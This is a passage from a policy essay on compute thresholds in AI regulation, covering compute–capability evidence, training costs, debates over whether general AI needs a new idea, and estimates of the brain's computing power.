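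If those differences roughly follow a bell curve, then when one model has ten times the compute of another from the same company and period, the one with less compute would score higher about one time in eight. With a threefold difference, it would do so about three times in ten. These figures are rough, and most of the models behind them are far smaller than any the thresholds cover. Still, they suggest that a threshold separates models at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP quite reliably, but hardly separates models at 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 at all.

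The relationship also seems flatter among larger models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the half of the major developers' models trained with the most compute, b fell from 0.79 to 0.47, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 61%. That estimate comes from 61 models, and a single test may be a poor measure of differences between strong models. But the legal thresholds lie at the upper end, where regulators may learn less from a given difference in compute.

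GPT-5 shows what a misplaced case looks like. Ho and colleagues rated 179 models on a common scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They made no use of compute in building the scale, so it is a fair check. GPT-4.5 got 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.65. That difference is about as large as a year's progress at the frontier, and the better model had used less training compute. Anyone ranking OpenAI's models by compute alone would have paid more attention to the wrong one. (Epoch AI expected the next generation, GPT-6, to need more compute again.)

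Company-wide spending shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and treats the gap as a huge handicap for the smaller firms. Yet Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them from developers at a similar disadvantage, trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. The companies with the most compute were ahead, as defenders of thresholds would predict, but not by much.

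All of this evidence is about capability, and no dataset of comparable size relates compute to harm. The last step in Heim and Koessler's argument, from capability to risk, therefore rests on reasoning. That reasoning is sensible, but risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society is prepared, and these don't change when a developer uses more training compute.

### Cutting compute to escape the rule

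Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to dodge, because a developer who uses less compute with the same method gets a worse model. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but it still has to do the computation that training requires.

The larger the training run a company had planned, the more capability it loses by staying under a threshold. If it halves a planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP to stay just under the American threshold, a model that would have scored 50% loses about four to six points, on the estimates above. Some companies might accept that loss to avoid heavy duties, but they would be unlikely to accept it just to avoid publishing a transparency report. A company that had planned a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 90% and would probably fall behind the frontier.

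Better methods can keep a dangerous model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard such methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion, since developers would want them anyway. That is a fair account of developers' motives, but the regulator would still miss the model. Pistillo and colleagues mention that a company might also train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Ansari credits Pistillo and another co-author with identifying four more techniques for reaching frontier abilities below the threshold, including reusing parts of existing models. A later section discusses how well such models perform.

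### A filter that decides who gets a closer look

Given these errors, Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should go with duties that impose little burden and can be reversed, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests of ability and risk assessments to decide what the developer has to do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

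Other fields use filters of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a thorough assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, even though some of these platforms may be harmless.

Heim and Koessler want the filter to let governments see what the leading developers are building and to make those developers spend enough on studying the risks. They would also let a threshold trigger some precautions, such as strong security for the model's parameters, if the developer can drop those precautions once tests show the model is harmless. They are unsure whether thresholds make sense for specialised biology models, which need roughly a hundredth of the compute and depend more on the quality of their data.

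The best argument for filtering models before testing them is the cost of testing them all. Some critics want regulators to measure dangerous abilities directly, but Transformer replies that this would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such danger. Large companies could afford those tests, but many start-ups couldn't. Any system of testing needs a way to choose which models to test, though some other cheap measure might do that better than compute.

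This reasoning supports the triggers now in force but not a ceiling on training compute, because a ceiling would prevent developers from training models that tests might have shown to be harmless.

### What a run costs, and who can pay

The sixth claim, that thresholds spare small developers, depends on how much training costs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. To match their totals, each chip would also have to perform about 700 trillion FLOP per second, whereas Meta's achieved about 400 trillion when it trained Llama 3.

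At Meta's speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and 10^26 takes about 70 million. Renting an H100 cost $1.49 to $6.98 an hour in October 2026, according to the latest update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance.

| Rent per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.49 (lowest listed) | $10 million | $103 million |
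| $5.97 (Amazon, booked in advance) | $41 million | $415 million |
| $6.98 (highest listed) | $48 million | $485 million |

A developer who trains in a less precise number format can get more operations out of each chip and pay perhaps half as much. On the other hand, the table leaves out salaries, data, and the experiments and failed runs before the final run.

Heim and Koessler expected costs to fall, since the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. But a chip shortage has counteracted this for renters. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median hourly rent for the group of chips that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest generation, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although those chips also do more work per hour. The price barrier has therefore remained higher than its defenders had reason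 to expect, at least for now.

A university group running a hundred H100s day and night would need about eight years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about eighty to reach the American threshold of 10^26. No hobbyist or ordinary academic lab will cross either threshold by training a model from scratch. But a well-funded start-up or a national research programme could afford the $10 million to $50 million needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold spares small developers less reliably than the American one.

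The leading companies can afford either amount. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $110 million a day. At the prices in the table, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost one to five days of that spending. The same run at today's prices would have cost at least a quarter of the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023.

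As more companies train models above the threshold, it will become less precise at singling out the richest. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from none two years earlier. The revenue tests in the American state laws reduce this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for large companies.

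## Does general AI depend on a new idea rather than more computing?

The critics' argument has four premises, though few critics spell them all out:

1. Present methods lack something that general intelligence needs.
2. A new idea will supply it, and more of the same will not.
3. With that idea, a modest amount of computing is enough.
4. Somebody can find the idea without large computers.

If all four are true, limits on computing do not govern whether general AI arrives.

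Premises 1 and 2 don't establish on their own that a compute ceiling would fail to stop general AI. Suppose general AI does need a new idea, but using that idea takes 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling at 10^26 would still stop it. Or suppose larger language models would eventually become general AI, but another method could produce it with little compute. A ceiling would then block the larger models but not the other method. The first two premises add that larger language models wouldn't lead to general AI, so blocking them wouldn't even delay it.

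People who accept premise 1 disagree about what is missing. The same piece of evidence can sink one version and leave another untouched.

### Understanding in place of speed

The oldest version of the argument that general AI depends on a new idea comes from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, had a top speed of about 160 million FLOP per second. At that speed, it would have needed about two billion years to reach Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

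McCarthy thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. If a program needed an enormous amount of computation to match a person, he took that as a sign that its designers didn't understand the mechanism the person was using. In chess, for example, beating the world champion by brute force took a machine that could examine 200 million positions per second, but McCarthy expected programs to need far less computation once researchers understood how people play. Go programs were still very bad in 2007, which he blamed on their inability to divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts interact.

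In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the same two games. He wrote that chess researchers who tried to build in human understanding lost to deep search on special hardware, and that the same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods that did more computation also beat methods based on knowledge of the vocal tract or of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that general methods that can use more computing work best in the end, "and by a large margin".

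Each of them turned out to be partly right about the games. AlphaZero, a program Google DeepMind's researchers described in 2018, beat the best conventional chess program while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with the other program's 60 million. So McCarthy was right that a program could play superb chess with far less calculation during a game. But AlphaZero acquired its understanding by playing against itself, not from researchers, and generating those games took thousands of specialised chips.

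Both claims are hard to refute. If a company built general AI with an enormous computer, McCarthy could still say that a small one would have been enough for someone who understood the problem. He might be right, but that wouldn't matter to a regulator if the wasteful method arrived first. Sutton's evidence has a different weakness. He picked his four histories with hindsight, and in all of them the losing approach was to build human knowledge of a subject into a program. None tested a bigger computer against a better way of learning, which is the comparison most of today's critics have in mind.

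### Making new explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the missing idea is philosophical. In his essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012), he has no doubt that general AI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object, including a brain. But he argued that researchers had made no progress towards it in six decades because they had the wrong theory of knowledge.

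Deutsch's own theory comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this view, people find explanations by guessing, criticising the guess and trying again, rather than by extracting them from data. The hard part is making the guess. Deutsch (2019) argues that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting confidence in a hypothesis as evidence comes in, can choose among existing guesses but can't produce a new one. He thinks programmers won't know what they are trying to program until somebody explains how people produce new guesses.

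Deutsch finds it plausible that we are missing "just a single idea" for building general AI. He argues that since people can create explanations and apes can't, the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

The argument from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. The two genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters. At two bits a letter, that is almost 9 megabytes, enough for a long program, although most of the differences probably do nothing. Some of them also help build a brain about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. A small genetic change with huge effects might therefore reflect either a new idea or a larger version of an old design. Even a short program can need a lot of computing, since a few hundred lines of code can keep a data centre busy for months.

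Unlike most critics, Deutsch has accepted a test for general AI. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he met Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, for a public conversation on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum physics. The Decoder reports that Deutsch would find this convincing if the model could also explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. He cares about the choice of problem because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing what to pursue.

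Without that, he gives present systems no credit. In *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Siskin summarises one of his talks with the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, has a version that is easier to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. What matters is how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Very roughly:

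intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new skills learned / (prior knowledge + experience)

Two systems that play a game equally well can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed ten practice games to reach that level and the other needed ten million.

Chollet designed a test called ARC to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o, released four years later and built with much more computing, scored about 5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7%. It scored 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute to answer.

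Those results support both sides. Making language models bigger had hardly raised the score, while a new method raised it in a single step. Chollet, who had said a new method would be needed, called o3 a genuine breakthrough. But the new method also worked better with more computing, which fits Sutton's lesson.

Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version of the test in March 2025, and the best models then scored in the low single digits out of 100. By December some had passed 50%, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85%. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Its score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a person, so it comes closer to Chollet's definition than the first two versions. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but launch scores don't predict later scores well,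 as the gains on the second version showed within a year.

Chollet has said he will accept that general AI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. High scores on the grid puzzles show that current methods can deal with unfamiliar problems, but they don't show whether those methods learn as efficiently as people do, since o3 had trained on many of the public puzzles and did far more work on each one than a person would.

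The most striking evidence that something is missing comes from language. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. A child of 13 has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to estimates from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text. The model was therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as many words as the child had heard.

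But a child does more than listen. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has often used a rough estimate in his talks. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry something like two million bytes per second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes. Llama 3's training text, at around four bytes per token, comes to 6 × 10^13. Counted this way, the child has had slightly more data than the model. (Children born blind learn to talk and reason too, so all that visual data can't be essential.)

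LeCun concludes that text provides too little information to learn from. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a "world model", which predicts the consequences of an action in abstract terms instead of predicting every word or pixel. The system would plan by testing actions in the model before taking them. He often compares AI systems with a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. If a system based on a language model learned to drive that quickly, without first training on huge amounts of recorded driving, that would be strong evidence against his view.

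He has also offered a mathematical argument that language models can't be reliable over long stretches. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. The formula assumes that the model never goes back to correct a mistake, but reasoning models routinely do.

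### A different way to learn

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a different method is coming. In his view, intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and the same algorithm learns to see, to speak and to do physics. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about the cortex but still don't know how it works. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation that could do what people do. So the brain already uses a learning method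 capable of general intelligence, but nobody has yet discovered what it is.

This is a good argument that another method is possible, but a much weaker one that the present method will fail. Byrnes believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but he says he won't argue for that there and adds that he could be wrong. The cortex also gives little indication of timing. Researchers have been trying to understand it for decades, and Byrnes guesses at 5 to 25 years.

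One reason Byrnes gives to expect a limit is that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them a fast start but limits them to what people already know. The brain isn't restricted in this way. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created one among themselves, whereas a language model trained on no language would never produce any. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, explains that Byrnes instead expects a brain-like AI based on "actor-critic" reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to judge how well things are going.

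Byrnes's test for general AI is whether it can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He predicts that language models will never do this, whatever tools or extra training they get.

Sutton now agrees with much of this, even though others cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build ever larger language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he says that language models mimic people, have no goals of their own and don't learn from the results of their actions. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He finds it bizarre that anyone expects expertise from a system whose parameters never change during use.

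Richard Sutton has not changed his mind about computing. He calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson". They put vast amounts of computing to use, but they depend on human writing, which is in finite supply. A system that learned from its own experience wouldn't run out of data.

In July 2026 Sutton started a company, Oak Lab, to build such a system. Its goal is an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). According to a Chinese news report, Sutton said that month that he couldn't yet build his design and that general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

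Patel asked Sutton why researchers shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. This generalisation about researchers' habits is the part of his case that later events have tested most. Developers have since put more and more of their computing into reinforcement learning on top of language models, so the models do now learn from trial and reward, at least until release.

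### The proofs of 2026

Sutton went further in another July speech. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports him as saying that current large models can only reproduce existing knowledge and can't discover anything new by themselves. This claim no longer held by the end of the year.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science since 2002. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method for doing so is likely to exist. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

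A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that each step was valid.

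These results refute any version of premise 1 on which present methods can only recombine what people have already written, because a proof that had eluded specialists for decades was not in the training data. They also weaken Byrnes's claim that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling, at least in mathematics. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate his case. He wrote that nobody had solved it despite a $1 million prize, but that the proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight, and that a simple core of intelligence might likewise be undiscovered. A language model then helped to find a proof, which was 17 million lines long. A short proof may exist, but the example now gives his argument little support.

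The result also counts against LeCun's formula. If each of those 17 million lines had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the odds of a correct proof would have been about 1 in 24 million. The proof succeeded because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can then try again. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks like planning a company's strategy or developing a theory of history, where no checker can reject a bad step within seconds.

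A year earlier, Sutton had told Patel that finding a proof is more like planning, with a clear goal and consequences that a machine can compute, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience. So the proofs contradict what he said in July but fit his wider theory quite well, because a model that proposes a step, gets a verdict and adjusts is learning, or at least searching, by trial and error.

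Deutsch's version is harder to judge. Proposing a step and having a checker reject it looks a lot like Popper's guessing and criticism, and Moshkovitz's remark suggests that some of the guesses were new. But Deutsch's test also requires an explanation, and the Riemann proof doesn't provide one, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

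Claude also did not choose the problem, which Alpöge had been drawn to since his student days. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relates his account that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof fails to meet two of Deutsch's three criteria. A sceptic might fairly ask whether most human mathematicians would meet them, since they often take their problems from a supervisor.

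The result doesn't count against Chollet's claim, because a proof isn't evidence of how much experience the prover needed. McCarthy could even have cited the result as support, as a case where 17 million lines of calculation took the place of understanding.

The part of premise 1 that remains is narrower than the slogan that AI can't have new ideas. Present systems still seem to learn from far more data than people need, and their parameters normally stay fixed after release. Proving a theorem that a mathematician has chosen is also far short of Byrnes's test of running a large business unaided. These gaps are reasons not to call any present system general AI. But each is a matter of degree or something developers can work on starting from present systems, and none is obviously insurmountable.

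### Ideas that use more computing

The history of language models doesn't fit Premise 2's choice between new ideas and more computing. The best example is the transformer, the architecture that nearly all these models use.

Before 2017, most language software used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a developer who put a thousand chips to work on one long passage would have left most of them idle. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, and during training the computer works on every position in the passage at once, so developers could make use of the extra chips.

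Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and set a record for translating English into German. GPT-3 used the same basic idea with about 14,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 20 million times as much.

The transformer's advantage over older networks also depended on the length of the text. When Kaplan and colleagues compared them in 2020, the older networks predicted the first words of a passage about as well as the transformer but did worse on later ones. Byrnes cites the same comparison to argue, reasonably, that nobody can predict how an undiscovered method will scale from the scaling curves of today's methods.

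General AI has depended on both new ideas and more computing. Much of the computing since 2017 would have been wasted without the transformer, which would have remained a good method for machine translation if developers hadn't trained it with so much computing. Reasoning models also came from a new idea, a training method that let developers use extra computing in two more ways, for reinforcement learning and when models answer questions.

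Sutton's essay was about which ideas to look for, and he has been trying to correct the popular reading that it argued for large computers in place of ideas. He told Sequoia Capital that AI does need clever algorithms, "but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation".

Premise 2 is probably true if it means only that general AI will require more new ideas. Several have arrived in the past decade, and it would be strange if there were no more to come. The premise has much less support if it means that a new idea will take the place of computing, because the most important ideas so far have made large computers more valuable. The brain is the main reason to think the next idea might be different, but nobody knows how to copy it.

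For a regulator, the kind of new idea matters more than whether general AI needs one. If the next breakthrough resembles the transformer, thousands of people may read about it in the same week, but the companies with the most chips will benefit most, and compute rules already cover them. If it resembles what Byrnes expects, a single gaming chip might be enough to train a general AI, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not apply.

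## How much computing would general AI need if the method were known?

Premise 3 is that once somebody has the missing idea, a modest amount of computing will be enough for general AI. That could mean enough to run a system or enough to train one, and the two amounts can differ greatly. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

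The legal thresholds count only the computing used in training. If general AI took 10^27 FLOP to train, every threshold now in force would apply to its developer, even if the system could run on a laptop. Estimates of the computing needed to train and run general AI usually start from the human brain, since it is the only general intelligence anyone can examine.

### Counting what the brain does

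Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He made the estimate for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts.

The method he trusts most starts from the signals between neurons, the brain's nerve cells. A neuron fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. In his own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith counts how often a spike arrives at a synapse:

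10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second

He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each arriving signal on the receiving neuron, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He thinks learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling probably don't add much, though he is unsure about learning.

Another method estimates the computing needed for a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second would do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. That implies between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. Newer neural-network models of the retina imply 10^16 to 10^20, so the method's estimates differ by a factor of up to 100 million.

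Physics provides an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, a rule known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature pays for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that. (Carlsmith also mentions a method based on how much information moves around the brain, but he barely develops it.)

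Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A single Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 10^15. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers, and he assumes that the computer has enough memory. Other people's ranges are even wider. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* puts the brain between 10^12 and 10^28 FLOP per second, a range its author calls "hilariously wide".

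Even a perfect count of the brain's computation would not give the minimum needed for general AI. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only example is an old one nearby. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the builder still doesn't know whether 50,000 would be.

### One gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like method to replace language models, starts from Carlsmith's figures and argues for lower ones. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates what hardware could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method became widely known. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming computer sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human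 speed or faster.

Byrnes has in mind a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. He uses the count of spikes to argue that this is enough. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk, and he thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1. That gives 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals per second. He allows one FLOP for each, citing a model in which the synapses on a neuron do little more than simple logic (a branch of the neuron responds if *these* ten synapses fire together, *or* those ten). The total is at most about 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly what the card can do.

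Byrnes thinks the real requirement is much lower, because programmers who understood how the brain learns would write that method directly for a computer chip, without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes would therefore lower the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number.

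In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulators good enough to play games on ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted to emulate the console perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, at a thousand times the console's speed. Leaving out needless detail therefore reduced the required clock speed by a factor of about 120.

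This is good evidence that exact imitation is wasteful. But even the less exact imitations needed a PC about eight times as fast as the console, so the example doesn't show that a program can do the job with less computing than the original. One FLOP per spike is also a drastic simplification, and that figure may already include some of the saving Byrnes wants to subtract.

Some tasks require far less computing than a brain does. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than a person. Byrnes guesses that a chess network like AlphaZero's has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Nobody knows whether a program could also do science with so little computing.

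Many people think Byrnes's figure is too low. When he wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times his upper bound. In a reply to Byrnes, the researcher David Dalrymple estimated 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, or 10^17 for the whole brain.

### Fitting a mind into 24 gigabytes

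A chip's speed doesn't help if its memory can't hold the system's knowledge. Storing the brain's 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, but an RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Byrnes avoids this problem by estimating how much a person knows instead of counting synapses. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it holds about 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as any one person. That would put one person's knowledge of language and facts at around 1 gigabyte. The areas that store it make up roughly a tenth of the cortex, so he puts the whole cortex at about 10 gigabytes. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

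Byrnes later raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says the change hardly affects his odds. But it makes the memory problem harder, because 100 gigabytes won't fit on the card. The rest of the computer might have room for the data, but the card would read it much more slowly from there.

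Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, objects to the whole approach. He accepts that the brain may hold much less information than its synapses could store, but he argues that a network often has to be large to compute efficiently, even if it stores little information. Graphics cards also reach their top speed only on large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. He estimates that a model with 10^14 synapses would need about 100 of these cards, because one card couldn't fetch the numbers from memory fast enough. Byrnes replies that if the extra synapses saved computing, the brain should accomplish more per operation than GPT-3 does, but he roughly estimates that it accomplishes about ten times less.

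Present models suggest that Cannell is right that memory is the main difficulty. When it writes ten tokens per second, the largest Llama 3 model uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a tenth of what an RTX 4090 can do. But its 405 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 17 times the card's memory. This is the weakest point of the claim about one gaming computer, but Premise 3 could still be true without that claim, since a small company can buy 100 gaming cards.

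### A home computer from 1995

The lowest well-known figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In an online discussion, the researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much people could gain from existing hardware by improving the algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually found a way to run general AI on "a home computer from 1995" (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Such a computer could perform perhaps 10^8 FLOP per second, a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central figure.

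He made the claim much less startling in his next sentence, where he said he didn't know whether it would take a hundred years or a thousand to get fairly close. This was a guess about the limits of human ingenuity, and it gives regulators no reason to expect general AI on an old PC within any period a law could plan for.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation, and Byrnes knows of no written justification. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that draws on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Yudkowsky's reason for distrusting estimates based on the brain. He argues that nobody would conclude that general AI must use about 20 watts because the brain does, so there is no reason to assume that it needs the same number of operations. In the conversation with Ngo, he added that switching to a different algorithm often saves far more computing than making the old one efficient.

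That is a fair objection to Carlsmith's and Byrnes's numbers, but it leaves Yudkowsky with little support for his own, because if the brain doesn't indicate how much computing general AI needs, we can't use it as evidence that the amount is small.

### Twenty years of learning

People become competent adults in about 20 years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, all the computing in those years comes to:

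10^15 FLOP per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is only about twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It is far below the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, but above 10^23, where Europe's light duties for general-purpose models begin. At October 2026 rental prices, a run of that size would cost between $650,000 and $3 million.

The result depends directly on the assumed rate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 either way:

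| Assumed brain rate (FLOP per second) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 at top speed | Time on 100 H100s at the speed Meta achieved | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 2.4 years | 2 days | None |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 240 years | 6 months | Europe's 10^23 |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 24,000 years | 50 years | Europe's 10^23 and 10^25 |

To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP within 20 years, the brain would have to run at 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second, slightly above the range given by Carlsmith's preferred method.

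The table also shows why running and training need separate estimates. A gaming computer that could just keep up with a person would take 20 years to work through 20 years of experience. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 80 such computers, or a method that learned faster than people do.

Present models have a very different balance between training and use. The largest Llama 3 model, writing ten tokens per second continuously, would use about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP in a year, so training it took as much computing as running it this way for 150,000 years. Byrnes points out that the equivalent figure for a person is 20 years, whereas the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky has put it at several hundred million years for future AI. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms differ.

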